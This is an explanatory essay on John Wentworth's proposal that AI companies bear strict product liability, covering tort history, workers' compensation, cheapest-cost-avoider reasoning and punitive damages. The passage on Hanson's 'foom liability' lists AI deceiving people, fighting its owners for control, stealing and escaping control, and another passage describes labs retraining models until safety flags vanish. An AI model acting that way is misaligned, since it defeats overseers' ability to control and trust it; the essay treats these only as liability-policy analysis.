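# John Wentworth's principles for product liability and their application to AI harms

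## What Wentworth argued and why

Product liability law decides when the maker or seller of a product must pay for the harm it causes. In December 2023 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher (someone who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend), argued that makers should bear far more of that cost than they do now. Under Wentworth's proposal, the maker of a widely available product, including an AI company, would usually pay even when a customer caused the harm by misusing the product, whether carelessly or on purpose to hurt someone. Wentworth, who is not a lawyer, made the argument in two posts on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk.

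The first post, *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance*, appeared on 8 December. Wentworth proposed an organisation that would look for people with claims against AI companies, supply them with lawyers and pick test cases in friendly courts. Regulators or legislators could also make AI companies liable, but Wentworth thought any route would need that organisation, so it made sense to start with the courts. The post suggested three kinds of lawsuit:

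- a class action by people whom a language model's hallucinations (confident false statements) had harmed;
- a suit by a celebrity or politician against the company whose model had produced deepfakes of them, that is, realistic fake images or video;
- a suit by an organisation whose employees or contractors had used a language model to fake reports, against the company that built the model.

Wentworth guessed that suits further down the list would set stronger precedents. In those cases someone else has plainly misused the model and could take most of the blame, so a company that lost anyway would find it harder to blame users next time.

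Wentworth was less concerned with faked reports than with lowering the risk of human extinction, and conceded in the governance post that no realistic liability rule would make companies insure against that. Wentworth hoped that lawsuits over ordinary harms would instead change how the companies worked internally. If a safety test raised a red flag at a major lab, Wentworth predicted, the staff would hold some meetings, retrain the model until the flag went away without fixing the underlying problem, and release it anyway. Wentworth expected that a company that had already paid for a few such failures would end up with a process that could stop a release, or what the post calls "safety processes with any actual teeth at all". The main support for this forecast was a single historical case, the shift of the cost of factory injuries from workers to employers.

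One commenter feared that lawsuits would dominate safety decisions and draw attention away from what is actually safe. Wentworth called the concern sensible, but thought that redirecting liability once companies took it seriously would be much easier than creating from scratch a process that could block a release.

Others objected to the lawsuits themselves. A commenter, Dweomite, asked whether Wentworth would want such rules even if AI never got any stronger, and compared them to making Adobe liable for kids who forge driver's licences in Photoshop, which would likely mean that all legal graphics software "will suck, forever". Another commenter thought a carmaker should be liable if a badly made battery catches fire and kills Alice, but not if Bob gets drunk and hits a tree at 70 miles an hour. Making cars, ladders or knives robust to misuse, this commenter wrote, "is not the manufacturer's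 job". Wentworth told Dweomite that the rules were "just totally reasonable" with or without extinction risk, and two days later answered both objections at length in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*. When a commenter asked whether this second post was a concrete proposal, Wentworth replied that it was "not intended to be a polished idea".

### The law Wentworth wanted to change

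A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation, even without a contract with the wrongdoer. In negligence, the most familiar kind, the person suing (the plaintiff) must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a short guide for members of the US Congress by the Congressional Research Service, gives product liability as a standard example of strict liability, but still lists a defect in the product among the things a plaintiff must prove. A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which equal the harm done. If the defendant behaved very badly, a court may add punitive damages to punish or deter. Wentworth objects to punitive damages as policy.

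American courts reached strict liability in stages. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, connects each stage to a new technology. In the nineteenth century, injured people could generally sue only a seller they had a contract with. After the arrival of the car, Judge Benjamin Cardozo's court allowed a negligence claim in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) against a manufacturer that had never dealt with the injured driver. With mass production, hardly anyone outside a factory could prove what had gone wrong inside it, and by the mid-twentieth century judges had begun to hold manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness.

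In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law strongly influence judges, included the idea in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. That section makes a commercial seller of a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" liable for the physical harm it causes, even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". The great majority of states adopted it, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a torts textbook.

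Most of the early cases concerned manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its design. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. Plaintiffs then turned to design defects, which are flaws in the plan itself and so affect every unit, and warning defects, which are failures to give adequate instructions or warnings. Judges were less comfortable applying strict liability to these defects. The test under Section 402A was whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, but for design defects courts increasingly asked whether the design's risks outweighed its benefits. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half the states have now dropped or restricted the older test.

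The Institute's third *Restatement*, of 1998, went further and required the plaintiff in a design case to point to a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey writes that most courts have not gone that far, but most do weigh risk against benefit in some form. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) records that many state legislatures also limited what injured people could recover, starting in the 1980s. By the time Wentworth wrote, liability for bad design was "strict" mostly in name, because juries in design cases were deciding something close to the negligence question of whether the maker's choice was reasonable. Wentworth wanted the law to move away from negligence.

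### The three principles

The first principle is that "user errors" are often design problems. If enough people use a product under enough different conditions, some of them will be tired, distracted or not very bright, and mistakes are almost certain. Telling users to be careful won't change that, so the only way to prevent damage is to design a product that tolerates mistakes. Wentworth extends the point to deliberate misuse in a single short paragraph, arguing that any widely available product will sometimes be used by people who mean harm.

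Wentworth gives the example of an aircraft ("I think the B-52 originally?") that had identical levers side by side for the landing gear and the flaps, the hinged wing panels that help an aircraft fly slowly. Pilots kept pulling up the wheels by mistake until somebody put a little rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever.

Writers usually trace the story to the B-17 bomber and to Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist who worked for the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Alphonse Chapanis* does. The plane cannot have been the B-52, which did not fly until 1952. According to *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997), the Army asked Chapanis in 1943 why pilots of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s so often retracted the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. Chapanis saw that the two controls sat next to each other and were identical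 or nearly identical. On the C-47 transport they were apart and worked differently, and its crews never made the mistake. The wartime remedy was to put a rubber-tyred wheel on one control and a small wedge on the other. Roscoe writes that pilots of the modified planes then stopped retracting their wheels after landing.

Roscoe was writing half a century later, largely from recollection and correspondence. On a hobbyists' forum, at least one contributor to *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls* doubts that the B-17 still had the problem by 1943 and thinks the B-25 is a likelier candidate. The details are therefore uncertain, but the psychology behind them has better support from peacetime evidence.

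In 1980 the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-80-56 through -58* reported on every accident in its files from 1975 to 1978 in which a pilot had retracted the landing gear by mistake. The Beech Bonanza made up about 30 percent of single-engine light aircraft with retractable gear but had 16 of the 24 accidents in that class. The Baron, its twin-engine relative, made up 16 percent of its class but had 21 of the 39 accidents. Per aircraft in service, the Bonanza had between four and five times as many of these accidents as the rest of its class, and the Baron had about six times as many. The board put most of the blame on the design of the cockpit, where the two knobs were hard to tell apart by touch, the controls were in non-standard places, and no latch guarded the landing-gear control.

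The Beech figures also support Wentworth's argument in a way the wartime story does not, because they show that a cheap remedy can exist for decades without a manufacturer adopting it. The wheel-shaped knob had been known since the war, but federal rules let Beech go on building a 35-year-old instrument panel. However, all these pilots wanted to keep their wheels down, so the levers are evidence about error and not about malice, which raises separate questions about who can prevent which harms.

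Wentworth's second principle is that "liability is not a ban". The example, which Wentworth thinks comes from David Friedman's book *Law's Order*, is a steam railway whose sparks sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. Banning trains would prevent the fires but also shut down the railway. If the railway instead has to pay for burnt crops, it can keep running as long as the trains are worth more than the damage.

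Wentworth's third principle concerns who should pay when more than one party could have prevented the harm. The farmer, for example, could perhaps plant clover, which burns less easily. Under Coase's theorem, the choice of who is liable makes no difference to efficiency if bargaining costs nothing and everyone strikes the best available deal, because a liable railway would pay the farmer to plant clover. Real bargaining is slow and expensive, so Wentworth wants to place liability where the fewest such deals are necessary. The third principle is that this usually means the party who can prevent the problem most cheaply, though Wentworth calls it only "a loose heuristic". The principle alone does not imply that manufacturers should be liable, and Wentworth accepts that in the clover case the farmer, who is the victim, may be the right person to bear the cost.

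Wentworth's case for holding manufacturers liable combines the first and third principles. One user can easily be careful on one occasion, but across all users and occasions some people will be careless, whatever the legal penalty. Wentworth concludes that only the designer can realistically prevent misuse "in aggregate". If liability should go to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, then the designer should usually pay. Wentworth uses the second principle to answer the objection that nobody could sell anything under such a rule. Makers would raise their prices to cover the expected claims, and products that do more good than harm would stay on the market.

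The word "only" is the weak point in Wentworth's argument. Somebody will almost certainly misuse a popular product, but the amount of misuse is not necessarily fixed. Penalties for drunk driving, for example, may reduce it without eliminating it. Wentworth has shown that holding users liable will not eliminate misuse, but his argument needs a stronger claim, because better design will not eliminate it either. The important question is how much harm each party can prevent and at what cost, and the answer may differ between products.

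Wentworth then applied these principles to Dweomite's Photoshop analogy. He thought it was decent, provided forged licences do harm that someone could sue over, but disagreed about the outcome. He expected Photoshop to become "mildly more expensive" and to include code that recognised driver's licences and blocked users from editing them. Alternatively, if users hated the restriction enough to pay to avoid it, Adobe would leave it out and cover the claims. Wentworth expected the makers of deepfake tools to pass the cost on to customers at first. Later they would license celebrities' faces, shut out the worst users and make their models harder to trick into ignoring their restrictions.

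A commenter replied that before modern computer vision, it would have been very difficult, and quite possibly impossible, to block forbidden edits without also blocking legitimate ones. The objection is fair for the Photoshop of the 1990s, when Adobe could only have paid the claims, the second of Wentworth's two outcomes. It is weaker for companies whose product is a model that can recognise images.

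### How far this goes beyond US law

Wentworth departs furthest from existing product liability law by not requiring a defect. A torts casebook on Open Casebook uses the example of Thomas Jenner, who drove into the Hammontrees' bicycle shop. Nothing suggested that the car had malfunctioned, so there was no defect on which to base a product claim. Wentworth would still have the carmaker pay in a typical accident of this kind. Manufacturers would in effect insure their customers and include the premium in the price of the car.

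Wentworth's position also differs from the 1998 *Restatement* on foreseeability. Under the *Restatement*, a design or warning is defective only in relation to "foreseeable risks". In the comments on the governance post, Wentworth said that ideally people harmed by AI products should not have to show that the harm was foreseeable, or at least that the company should have to prove it was not.

Under current law, manufacturers can be liable for some injuries caused by misuse. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), an early strict liability case, the California Supreme Court spoke only of products unsafe for their "intended use", and section 402A gave no remedy for injuries from mishandling. Courts today also ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. What counts as foreseeable is unclear, and in most situations a judge and jury decide it after a trial, according to In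 Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*. But a manufacturer can still raise misuse as a defence to a design or warning claim, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains, and in a design case it can usually also argue that its design was reasonable. Wentworth would remove both defences. One commenter illustrated the difference by returning to the aircraft example, in which a pilot can still grab the wrong lever even with a rubber wheel on the end of it. A court today might well decide that the manufacturer had done enough and the pilot had not, whereas under Wentworth's rule the manufacturer would pay for the crash.

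Wentworth admitted he did not know enough tort law to identify the key legal questions, but thought it "very plausible" that the lawsuits could go ahead without new statutes. That may be true when the plaintiff can point to a defect. Another commenter observed that in other cases, a liability strategy must either work within the existing rules or start by overhauling them.

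## Liability as a price on harm instead of a ban

Wentworth's second principle is that liability is not a ban. A sceptic in the comments on *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* gave an example that supports it. Suppose a car sells for $20,000 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. If the manufacturer must pay $10 million for each death, the expected cost is $1,000 per car, and the price rises to about $21,000. Anyone who values the car at more than that still buys it, whereas a ban would prevent them from doing so. Someone who values it at $20,500 does not buy it, which is the right outcome because the sale would have gained the buyer $500 but imposed $1,000 of expected harm on other people.

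The manufacturer can also reduce its expected claims by making its cars safer. A device that halves the risk saves $500 per car in expected claims, so it is worth fitting if it costs less than that. Wentworth expected carmakers to invest in devices such as sensors that detect alcohol in the air near the driver's seat. He also thought there would be little need for a car safety regulator, since people who wanted a car without seatbelts could pay extra to cover the claims it was likely to cause.

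The same commenter then described a case in which the higher price does no good. If the amount of terrorism depends on how many extremists are angry with the United States, making aircraft manufacturers pay for attacks would raise fares and reduce flying, but there would be just as many attacks. The lost trips that were worth taking would be what economists call a deadweight loss.

The commenter's example leaves out design. A maker who has to pay for the harm may make its product harder to misuse, even if lower sales make no difference. Liability is a pure loss only when neither fewer sales nor better design would reduce the harm. Many AI harms probably fall between the car and terrorist examples. If fewer people use an image generator, there will probably be fewer deepfakes, but a determined forger can switch to another tool, in which case raising the price of one product mostly moves the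 harm elsewhere.

Another objection is that sellers receive only part of the value of what they sell. Suppose a product brings $100 million of benefit, does $40 million of harm and earns its maker $20 million. Society is $60 million better off, but a maker paying for all the harm would lose $20 million and stop selling the product. Wentworth answered that prices would rise. In this example, buyers keep $80 million of the benefit, so they could afford to cover the maker's loss, and competitors under the same rule would have to raise their prices too.

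That answers much of the objection when the harm rises with each unit sold, as it does with cars. It works less well when some rivals can escape liability, or when the maker cannot charge more to the people who value the product most. It fails altogether for free products. A commenter pointed out that Microsoft gives away a version of Visual Studio, its programming software, and would probably stop if it had to pay for every virus somebody wrote with it. Wentworth answered a similar worry by saying that limited liability would protect open-source projects that make no money, but this answer does not apply to Microsoft.

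Buyers would also pay for lawyers and insurers, on top of the expected harm. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, an article on the American Law Institute's blog, argues that the usual case for strict liability leaves out what wider liability adds to the cost of compensating people through insurance. The $1,000 in the car example is therefore a minimum.

Wentworth's biggest complaint about the comments was that people kept predicting the end of whole industries without doing even a rough calculation. The complaint is fair, but he doesn't do one for deepfakes or hallucinations in his post either.

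### The evidence from workers' compensation

Wentworth's main historical evidence is workers' compensation, which 43 American states adopted between 1911 and 1921. Before then, an injured worker had to prove that the employer had been negligent. Even a negligent employer could avoid paying if the worker had also been careless, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if the danger was a normal part of the job. Under workers' compensation, the employer pays for injuries at work regardless of fault. The law fixes the payment for each type of injury, and in return the worker gives up the right to sue for more.

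Wentworth took the story from Jason Crawford's essay *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, on The Roots of Progress. Crawford writes that a fatal accident went from costing a company hundreds of dollars to costing it a few thousand, and that insurance premiums in many cases rose as much as fivefold. Companies set up safety departments, whose engineers put guards on moving parts and designed machines that would not start without the guards in place. In the steel industry, injuries fell from 80.8 per million hours worked in 1907 to 9.7 in 1939.

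A lot else changed during the three decades these figures cover. Electric motors replaced the belts and shafts that used to catch workers' arms and clothing, working weeks got shorter, and fewer workers were new to the job. Crawford cites an estimate by the historian Mark Aldrich that accounts for hours and turnover and still credits safety technology and practices with halving injury rates between 1926 and 1945. But this is an estimate of the effect of safety work, some of which would have happened without the new laws. Crawford notes that big companies such as US Steel and DuPont had begun some of the first safety programmes before those laws.

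A better test is to compare states that adopted the laws at different times. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, review the studies that did this. James Chelius used death certificates from 26 states for 1900 to 1940 to count deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87 percent of which happened in workplaces. He divided the deaths by the size of each state's labour force, compared the result with the national rate, and controlled for safety regulations. Death rates fell after states adopted workers' compensation. Buffum later reanalysed the same data with more control variables. He reproduced the fall with Chelius's method, but other reasonable methods gave a smaller effect that might have been zero.

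In coal mining, deaths went up. Fishback studied the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and found that the death rate was 28 percent higher under workers' compensation, after controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, strikes and days the mines were open. Buffum used a slightly different sample and found an increase of 19 percent.

Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent the accidents. A factory owner could put a guard on a blade, and a foreman could check on sixty men in about two hours. In a mine the same round could take all day, and many deaths came from roof falls in remote rooms where only the miner could watch the roof. Miners were paid by the ton, so stopping to set a new prop cost them money. Once they could count on compensation for an injury, some took more risks. Mine owners found it cheaper to pay the extra claims than to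 hire enough supervisors to prevent the accidents.

The coal result also rests on better data. Chelius had to use the size of the labour force to approximate the hours people spent near dangerous machines, and Fishback and Kantor warn that the resulting error could obscure what he was trying to measure. The coal statistics recorded the hours and days that miners worked. Some of the rise in coal deaths may reflect better reporting, though deaths are harder to hide than minor injuries.

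Later evidence is mixed too. In *The Control of Industrial Accidents*, Chelius used 1967 data on 2,627 firms in 13 states and found more injuries where employers covered a larger share of accident costs. Moore and Viscusi, whom Fishback and Kantor also cite, found that workers' compensation reduced modern workplace deaths.

So workers' compensation is weaker evidence than Wentworth took it to be. It suggests that making a company pay reduces accidents when the company can prevent them cheaply. The mine owners paid for the harm and carried on, as the second principle allows, and more miners died. Fishback and Kantor argue that the miners were no worse off because they had chosen to trade some safety for higher earnings. That argument doesn't apply to a stranger whose face appears in a deepfake, because the stranger made no such choice.

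The scheme also differed from Wentworth's proposal in ways that matter for AI. It paid workers at most two-thirds of their lost income, partly to keep them careful, and it paid nothing to workers who were drunk or had maliciously caused their own accidents. It therefore provides no evidence about what happens when a company has to pay for harm caused by malice. The company and its customers also did not always bear the full cost, since non-union workers in coal and lumber paid for part of their new benefits through lower wages.

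### Which harm to charge for

Doctors order pointless tests to protect themselves from malpractice lawsuits. Wentworth argued that this happens because the liability "isn't strict enough". The tests protect doctors only because courts ask whether a doctor followed the proper steps. If hospitals had to pay for harm to their patients regardless of fault, they would spend the money on things that work, like handwashing.

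A commenter asked why anyone would run a hospital under that rule. In the commenter's example, Jane has been in a car crash and will certainly die without treatment, but has an 80 percent chance of living with the best care. If a life is worth $12.5 million, a hospital that admits her takes on $2.5 million of expected liability, even though treating her prevents $10 million of expected harm. The hospitals that took the sickest patients would therefore owe the most.

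Wentworth had already suggested subtracting the background rate of death to avoid this problem. Another commenter proposed comparing each hospital's survival rate with the rate that good care should achieve. A hospital that saved 80 percent of patients like Jane would then owe nothing, and one that saved 79 percent would owe an average of $125,000 per patient.

As that commenter admitted, the difference would be very hard to measure. Out of 100 such patients, 20 would die on average, but chance alone would often produce 16 or 24 deaths. It would take more than 6,000 similar patients to distinguish reliably between 79 and 80 percent survival. The errors would not cancel out, because hospitals would pay damages in unlucky years but receive nothing in lucky ones.

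Someone else suggested that Jane could sign away her right to the payment. A commenter replied that every hospital would then make every patient sign such a waiver, which would eliminate the liability. A waiver would not cover harm to strangers, who have no contract with the company, so the company would still be liable for deepfakes even if every user of its software clicked "agree".

AI companies have the same baseline problem as hospitals. Suppose employees in some industry used to fake 100 reports a year by hand and now fake 130, all with a chatbot. The chatbot added only 30 fakes. If its maker had to pay for all 130, it would pay more than four times the harm the chatbot added, assuming the new fakes were no more damaging than the old ones. A court could in principle charge the maker for 23 percent of the damage in every case, but it would need to know how many reports people used to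 fake, and nobody has a count of the fakes that were never caught.

### Punitive damages

Wentworth writes that his younger self would have objected to this view by citing the woman who spilled McDonald's coffee in her lap and sued. If liability is only a price, McDonald's should have kept the coffee hot and paid for the occasional burn. Wentworth now blames the punitive damages in the case. An award set far above the harm to make a company change its behaviour works like a ban, and he concludes that "there absolutely must not be punitive damages". He allows one possible exception, for harms that are common but rarely lead to a claim.

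That exception may be larger than it looks. One commenter, citing Wikipedia, wrote that the woman had first asked McDonald's for $20,000 and received an offer of $800. The commenter argued that companies do whatever they can to avoid paying, and may end up paying for only 10 percent or even 1 percent of the harm they do. Injured workers also had trouble collecting full damages before workers' compensation. According to *The Irony of Reform* (Fishback 2006), lawyers took 25 to 40 percent of a worker's award, and the cost and delay of a lawsuit may have kept some people with good claims from collecting anything.

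If only one victim in ten recovers anything, each award has to be ten times the harm for the company to face the full cost. Such damages restore the price that Wentworth wants. His objection applies to awards that a court sets at whatever amount would make the company stop.

Another commenter rejected the idea of a price altogether. If safety equipment costs slightly more than the expected wrongful-death payments, a company that faces only compensatory damages will let people die, and the commenter compared this to letting the rich commit murder for a fee. Wentworth's framework cannot satisfy someone who thinks that certain harms should not be allowed no matter how much the company pays. Setting damages at the right level would address part of the objection. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*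 that American damages for a death usually leave out what the life was worth to the person who died.

The economist Robin Hanson wants punitive damages for a different reason. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. No court could award damages afterwards. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson suggests charging heavily for smaller accidents that resemble it, using the formula

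D = (M + H) · F^N

D is the total the company owes and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed amount above zero and F is a multiplier above one, and lawmakers would choose both. N is how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owners monitored it negligently;
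- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

Suppose lawmakers set M at $1 million and F at 2, and an AI agent deceives its owners, steals property and causes $10 million of harm. Three conditions apply, so the company owes $11 million × 2³, or $88 million. If all eight applied, it would owe about $2.8 billion for the same harm.

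Hanson chose a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts that it would limit them much, because a jury would still have to decide whether a system was "sorta kinda self-improving". He also sees no good reason to give all eight conditions equal weight. If liability is meant to be a price on harm, the more serious problem is that the formula doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe was, so the company could pay far too much or far too little, depending on M and F.

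Weil's own proposal starts from that likelihood. When an AI system causes harm that a court can compensate, and the way it failed shows that it could have done something much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. These damages would be larger if precautions against the smaller harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

One of Weil's examples is a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million per life, the first risk comes to $1 billion and the second to $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people now alive. Weil would spread the $81 billion total over the smaller cases that do reach court. If the system could be expected to cause ten such cases, the award in each would be $8.1 billion. If it had only a one in ten chance of causing one, the award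 would have to be $810 billion.

Developers who expected to pay such sums could still release a system whose benefits were greater than its risks, so Weil's punitive damages work as the kind of price Wentworth wants. The damages would be hard to calculate, because experts disagree enormously about the probability of an AI catastrophe and a jury would have to choose between them. Weil thinks rough estimates would be good enough, as long as juries were not consistently too high or too low. Current law is also an obstacle, since punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the US Constitution limits their size relative to compensatory damages.

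An economic model in Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* gives Weil's approach some support. It covers products such as self-driving cars, which can injure people in ordinary accidents and also carry a small risk of harm too large for the maker to pay for. In the model, makers may give the AI too much autonomy. Charging them more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can correct this and leave society better off, even if they then spend less on research. But when the research is aimed specifically at the extreme risk, liability cannot produce a fully efficient result in the model, and regulation that limits the risk directly can do better. The model also does not establish how far damages should exceed the harm for any real product.

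### Harms too large to compensate

Wentworth had already conceded that liability would not make companies insure against extinction. A commenter argued that the same was true of a disaster that killed 10 million people, because the damages would far exceed the company's worth, and Wentworth replied that this was "basically right". At $10 million per life, the damages would be $100 trillion. Weil understands that the largest insurance policies now pay out about $10 billion.

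Weil's punitive damages are meant to close this gap, but they depend on smaller accidents happening first. If an AI system's first accident were a catastrophe, courts would have had no earlier case in which to charge the developer for the risk. A developer that thought the danger was imaginary might not be deterred either, since it would not expect to pay.

Weil would address that second problem by requiring developers to buy liability insurance before they release a system. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the system could do, and the developer could release it if an insurer would cover that harm at a price the developer could afford. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on AI and the American insurance market, likewise recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, along with wider punitive damages for catastrophes that nobody can insure.

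Compulsory insurance can turn liability from a price into a ban, because a developer that cannot find an insurer cannot release its product. In a post on foom liability, one LessWrong writer at first took Hanson's scheme for a near-total ban on advanced AI, but came to prefer it to a ban or a pause. The writer suggested making the most ambitious labs insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. If Weil is right about the largest policies, only the bottom of that range is available today, and a lab required to insure for more would have to wait until an insurer would cover it.

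## Who can prevent misuse most cheaply

Making a party pay for harm reduces accidents only if that party can help prevent them, as the coal mines showed. Wentworth's third principle is a way to choose that party. It starts from the economist Ronald Coase's theorem. Adding numbers to the railway example makes the reasoning easier to follow.

Suppose sparks from the trains burn $1,000 of the farmer's crops each year. The railway could stop the sparks with a guard that costs $600 a year, but the farmer could avoid the fires more cheaply by planting clover, which would cost $300 in lost profit.

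If the railway is not liable, the farmer plants clover, because losing $300 is better than losing $1,000. If the railway is liable, it could fit the guard, but it would save $150 by instead paying the farmer, say, $450 to plant clover, which would leave the farmer $150 ahead. The farmer plants clover in both cases, and liability only determines who bears the cost.

Now suppose making this deal costs $400 in lawyers' fees and wasted time. A liable railway would have to spend at least $700 to get the clover planted, so it buys the $600 guard instead. The crops are safe, but preventing the fires has cost twice as much as necessary. If the farmer had to bear the loss, the farmer would plant clover for $300 without needing a deal. If the guard cost $300 and the clover $600, it would be better to make the railway liable.

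Bargaining gets harder as more people become involved. Friedman gives the example in *Implications of Coase for Law* of a steel mill whose smoke reaches a hundred landowners. If the mill has the right to pollute, each landowner hopes the others will pay the mill to stop. If the landowners have a right to clean air, the mill needs permission from all of them, and any one can hold out for a bigger payment. Bargaining is even harder for the victim of a deepfake, since nobody knows in advance which stranger will make one or with what software. When bargaining is this hard, it matters a great deal whom the law makes liable in the first place.

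### The cheapest cost avoider

The principle is much older than Wentworth's post. Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, developed it in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Calabresi and Melamed summarised it in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) as putting the costs of accidents or pollution on whoever "can most cheaply avoid them". Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider. Calabresi and Hirschoff based a test for strict liability on the idea, and Sharkey has since applied it to AI.

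When a court doesn't know who the cheapest cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would charge the party that can most easily get that avoider to act. This supports Wentworth's case, because a company that runs a chatbot already deals with every user and can raise prices, check identities or close accounts. A victim usually has no contact with the user until the harm is done. So there is some reason to charge the company even when it is unclear whether the company or its users could prevent the harm more cheaply.

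Some scholars doubt that courts can apply the test. *Sparks Cases in Contemporary Law and Economic Scholarship* contrasts it with Austrian economics, which emphasises how little officials can know about other people's costs and how quickly those costs change. *Least Cost Avoidance* points out that parties who cannot see what precautions cost each other cannot predict whom a court will blame, so both take too little care. Wentworth's rule that makers should usually pay would reduce that uncertainty, but it would sometimes hold the wrong party liable.

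### The case for charging the maker

Wentworth's argument has four premises:

1. Some users of any widely available product will misuse it.
2. Making users liable will not stop this in aggregate.
3. Only better design can stop it.
4. Liability should usually go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

The first premise is nearly certain. If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in 100,000 wants to hurt someone, that is 1,000 people. But we can't infer from the premise how much harm they will do, or whether preventing it is worth the cost.

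The second premise is true only if "stop" means eliminate, since penalties may still deter some users.

Several commenters on *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* disputed the third premise. One wrote that a chainsaw's engine cannot detect when someone is using it for murder, and that a model in a new session lacks the context to recognise a request for a deepfake. Another replied that Wentworth must be imagining products that keep a lasting record of each user and perhaps watch them through a webcam. This commenter thought such products would be nearly impossible to debug, because their behaviour would depend on each user's record, and that simple tools that do one short task would be easier to misuse but probably safer.

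In a third objection, a commenter argued that engineering only lowers the odds of an accident, so strict liability would force makers to control their users. Aircraft manufacturers would have to approve pilots, and carmakers would have to ban bad drivers. But a company that runs an AI model on its own servers already has some of this control. Wentworth himself expected AI companies to shut out their worst users, which is not a design change. A more accurate third premise would therefore be that makers have some tools that nobody else has. This weaker premise is easier to defend, but it does not establish that those tools are the cheapest way to prevent the harm.

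The fourth premise works well when one party can prevent the harm alone. It is less helpful when several parties should take precautions, or when the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply doesn't intend to.

### Error and malice

The best objection in the comments was that Wentworth mostly ignored the difference between careless and malicious users. Design is often the cheapest way to prevent error because the maker changes the product once and saves every user the effort of being careful all the time. Suppose a wheel-shaped knob costs $100 and saves pilots $1 worth of extra attention at each landing. After 5,000 landings it has saved $5,000, not counting the accidents it prevented.

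When misuse is malicious, the user can instead prevent it more easily than the maker. Not committing fraud takes no effort, and even saves the user the work of carrying it out. The maker has to design against an intelligent opponent who can study the finished product and look for a way around its defences. The commenter concluded that, under Wentworth's third principle, the person who told the AI to write a fake report should pay for the harm, not the company that made the AI.

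Deliberate misuse is a serious problem for Wentworth, because two of his three proposed lawsuits involve it. Unlike a pilot who pulls the wrong lever by accident, a forger will keep trying to get past a safeguard. Suppose a filter blocks 99 percent of attempts to make a forbidden image, and each attempt is independent. A forger who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting the image, and one who tries 300 times has a 95 percent chance.

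The objection is weaker for a company that, unlike a chainsaw manufacturer, can respond to misuse after the sale. If the company closes an account after ten blocked attempts, the forger's chance of success falls to about 10 percent per account. The forger can open more accounts, but the company can make that slow or expensive.

Liability may also fail to influence the user who is, in theory, the cheapest cost avoider. A forger could refrain at no cost, but the threat of a lawsuit will have little effect on one who expects to stay anonymous or has no money to lose.

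Calabresi and Melamed treat deliberate harm differently from accidents. A driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone he might hit, so the law lets him drive and makes him pay for the damage. A thief, however, could have offered to buy what he stole. If he only had to pay its market value, anyone could take anything at a price the owner never agreed to, so Calabresi and Melamed favour criminal penalties. By the same reasoning, a forger should be punished as well as made to pay damages, but that does not settle who should compensate the victim if the forger cannot.

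### Precautions by victims

A commenter argued that the person who can prevent misuse most cheaply will more often be the victim than the manufacturer. For example, keeping an heirloom in a vault costs less than making a backpack that cannot carry stolen heirlooms. The commenter also asked whether, if the backpack's maker is liable, the maker of the thief's shoes is liable too. Friedman gives a similar example, in which someone builds a recording studio right next to a factory that has operated for twenty years without complaints. The cheapest solution would have been to build the studio at the other end of the lot.

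The victims in Wentworth's three lawsuits differ greatly in how easily they can prevent the harm. A celebrity can hardly keep pictures of their face away from people who make deepfakes. Someone who relies on a chatbot's answer can check it, though checking every answer would take away much of the benefit. An employer whose staff fake reports chose those employees, supervises them and can check samples of their work. The employer may well be the cheapest cost avoider, yet Wentworth expected this lawsuit to set the strongest precedent.

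Often both sides should take precautions. Suppose a simpler spark guard costs the railway $100 and prevents $400 of the $1,000 in damage, while clearing dry grass costs the farmer $50 and prevents another $300. If both act, they spend $150 and leave $300 of damage, for a total cost of $450. If the railway must pay for all the damage, it fits the guard, but the farmer has no reason to clear the grass and the total rises to $700. If the farmer bears all the damage, only the farmer acts and the total is $750. In *Railway Sparks*, Wilde describes the economists' worry that a fully compensated farmer would hardly care whether the crops went to market or burned.

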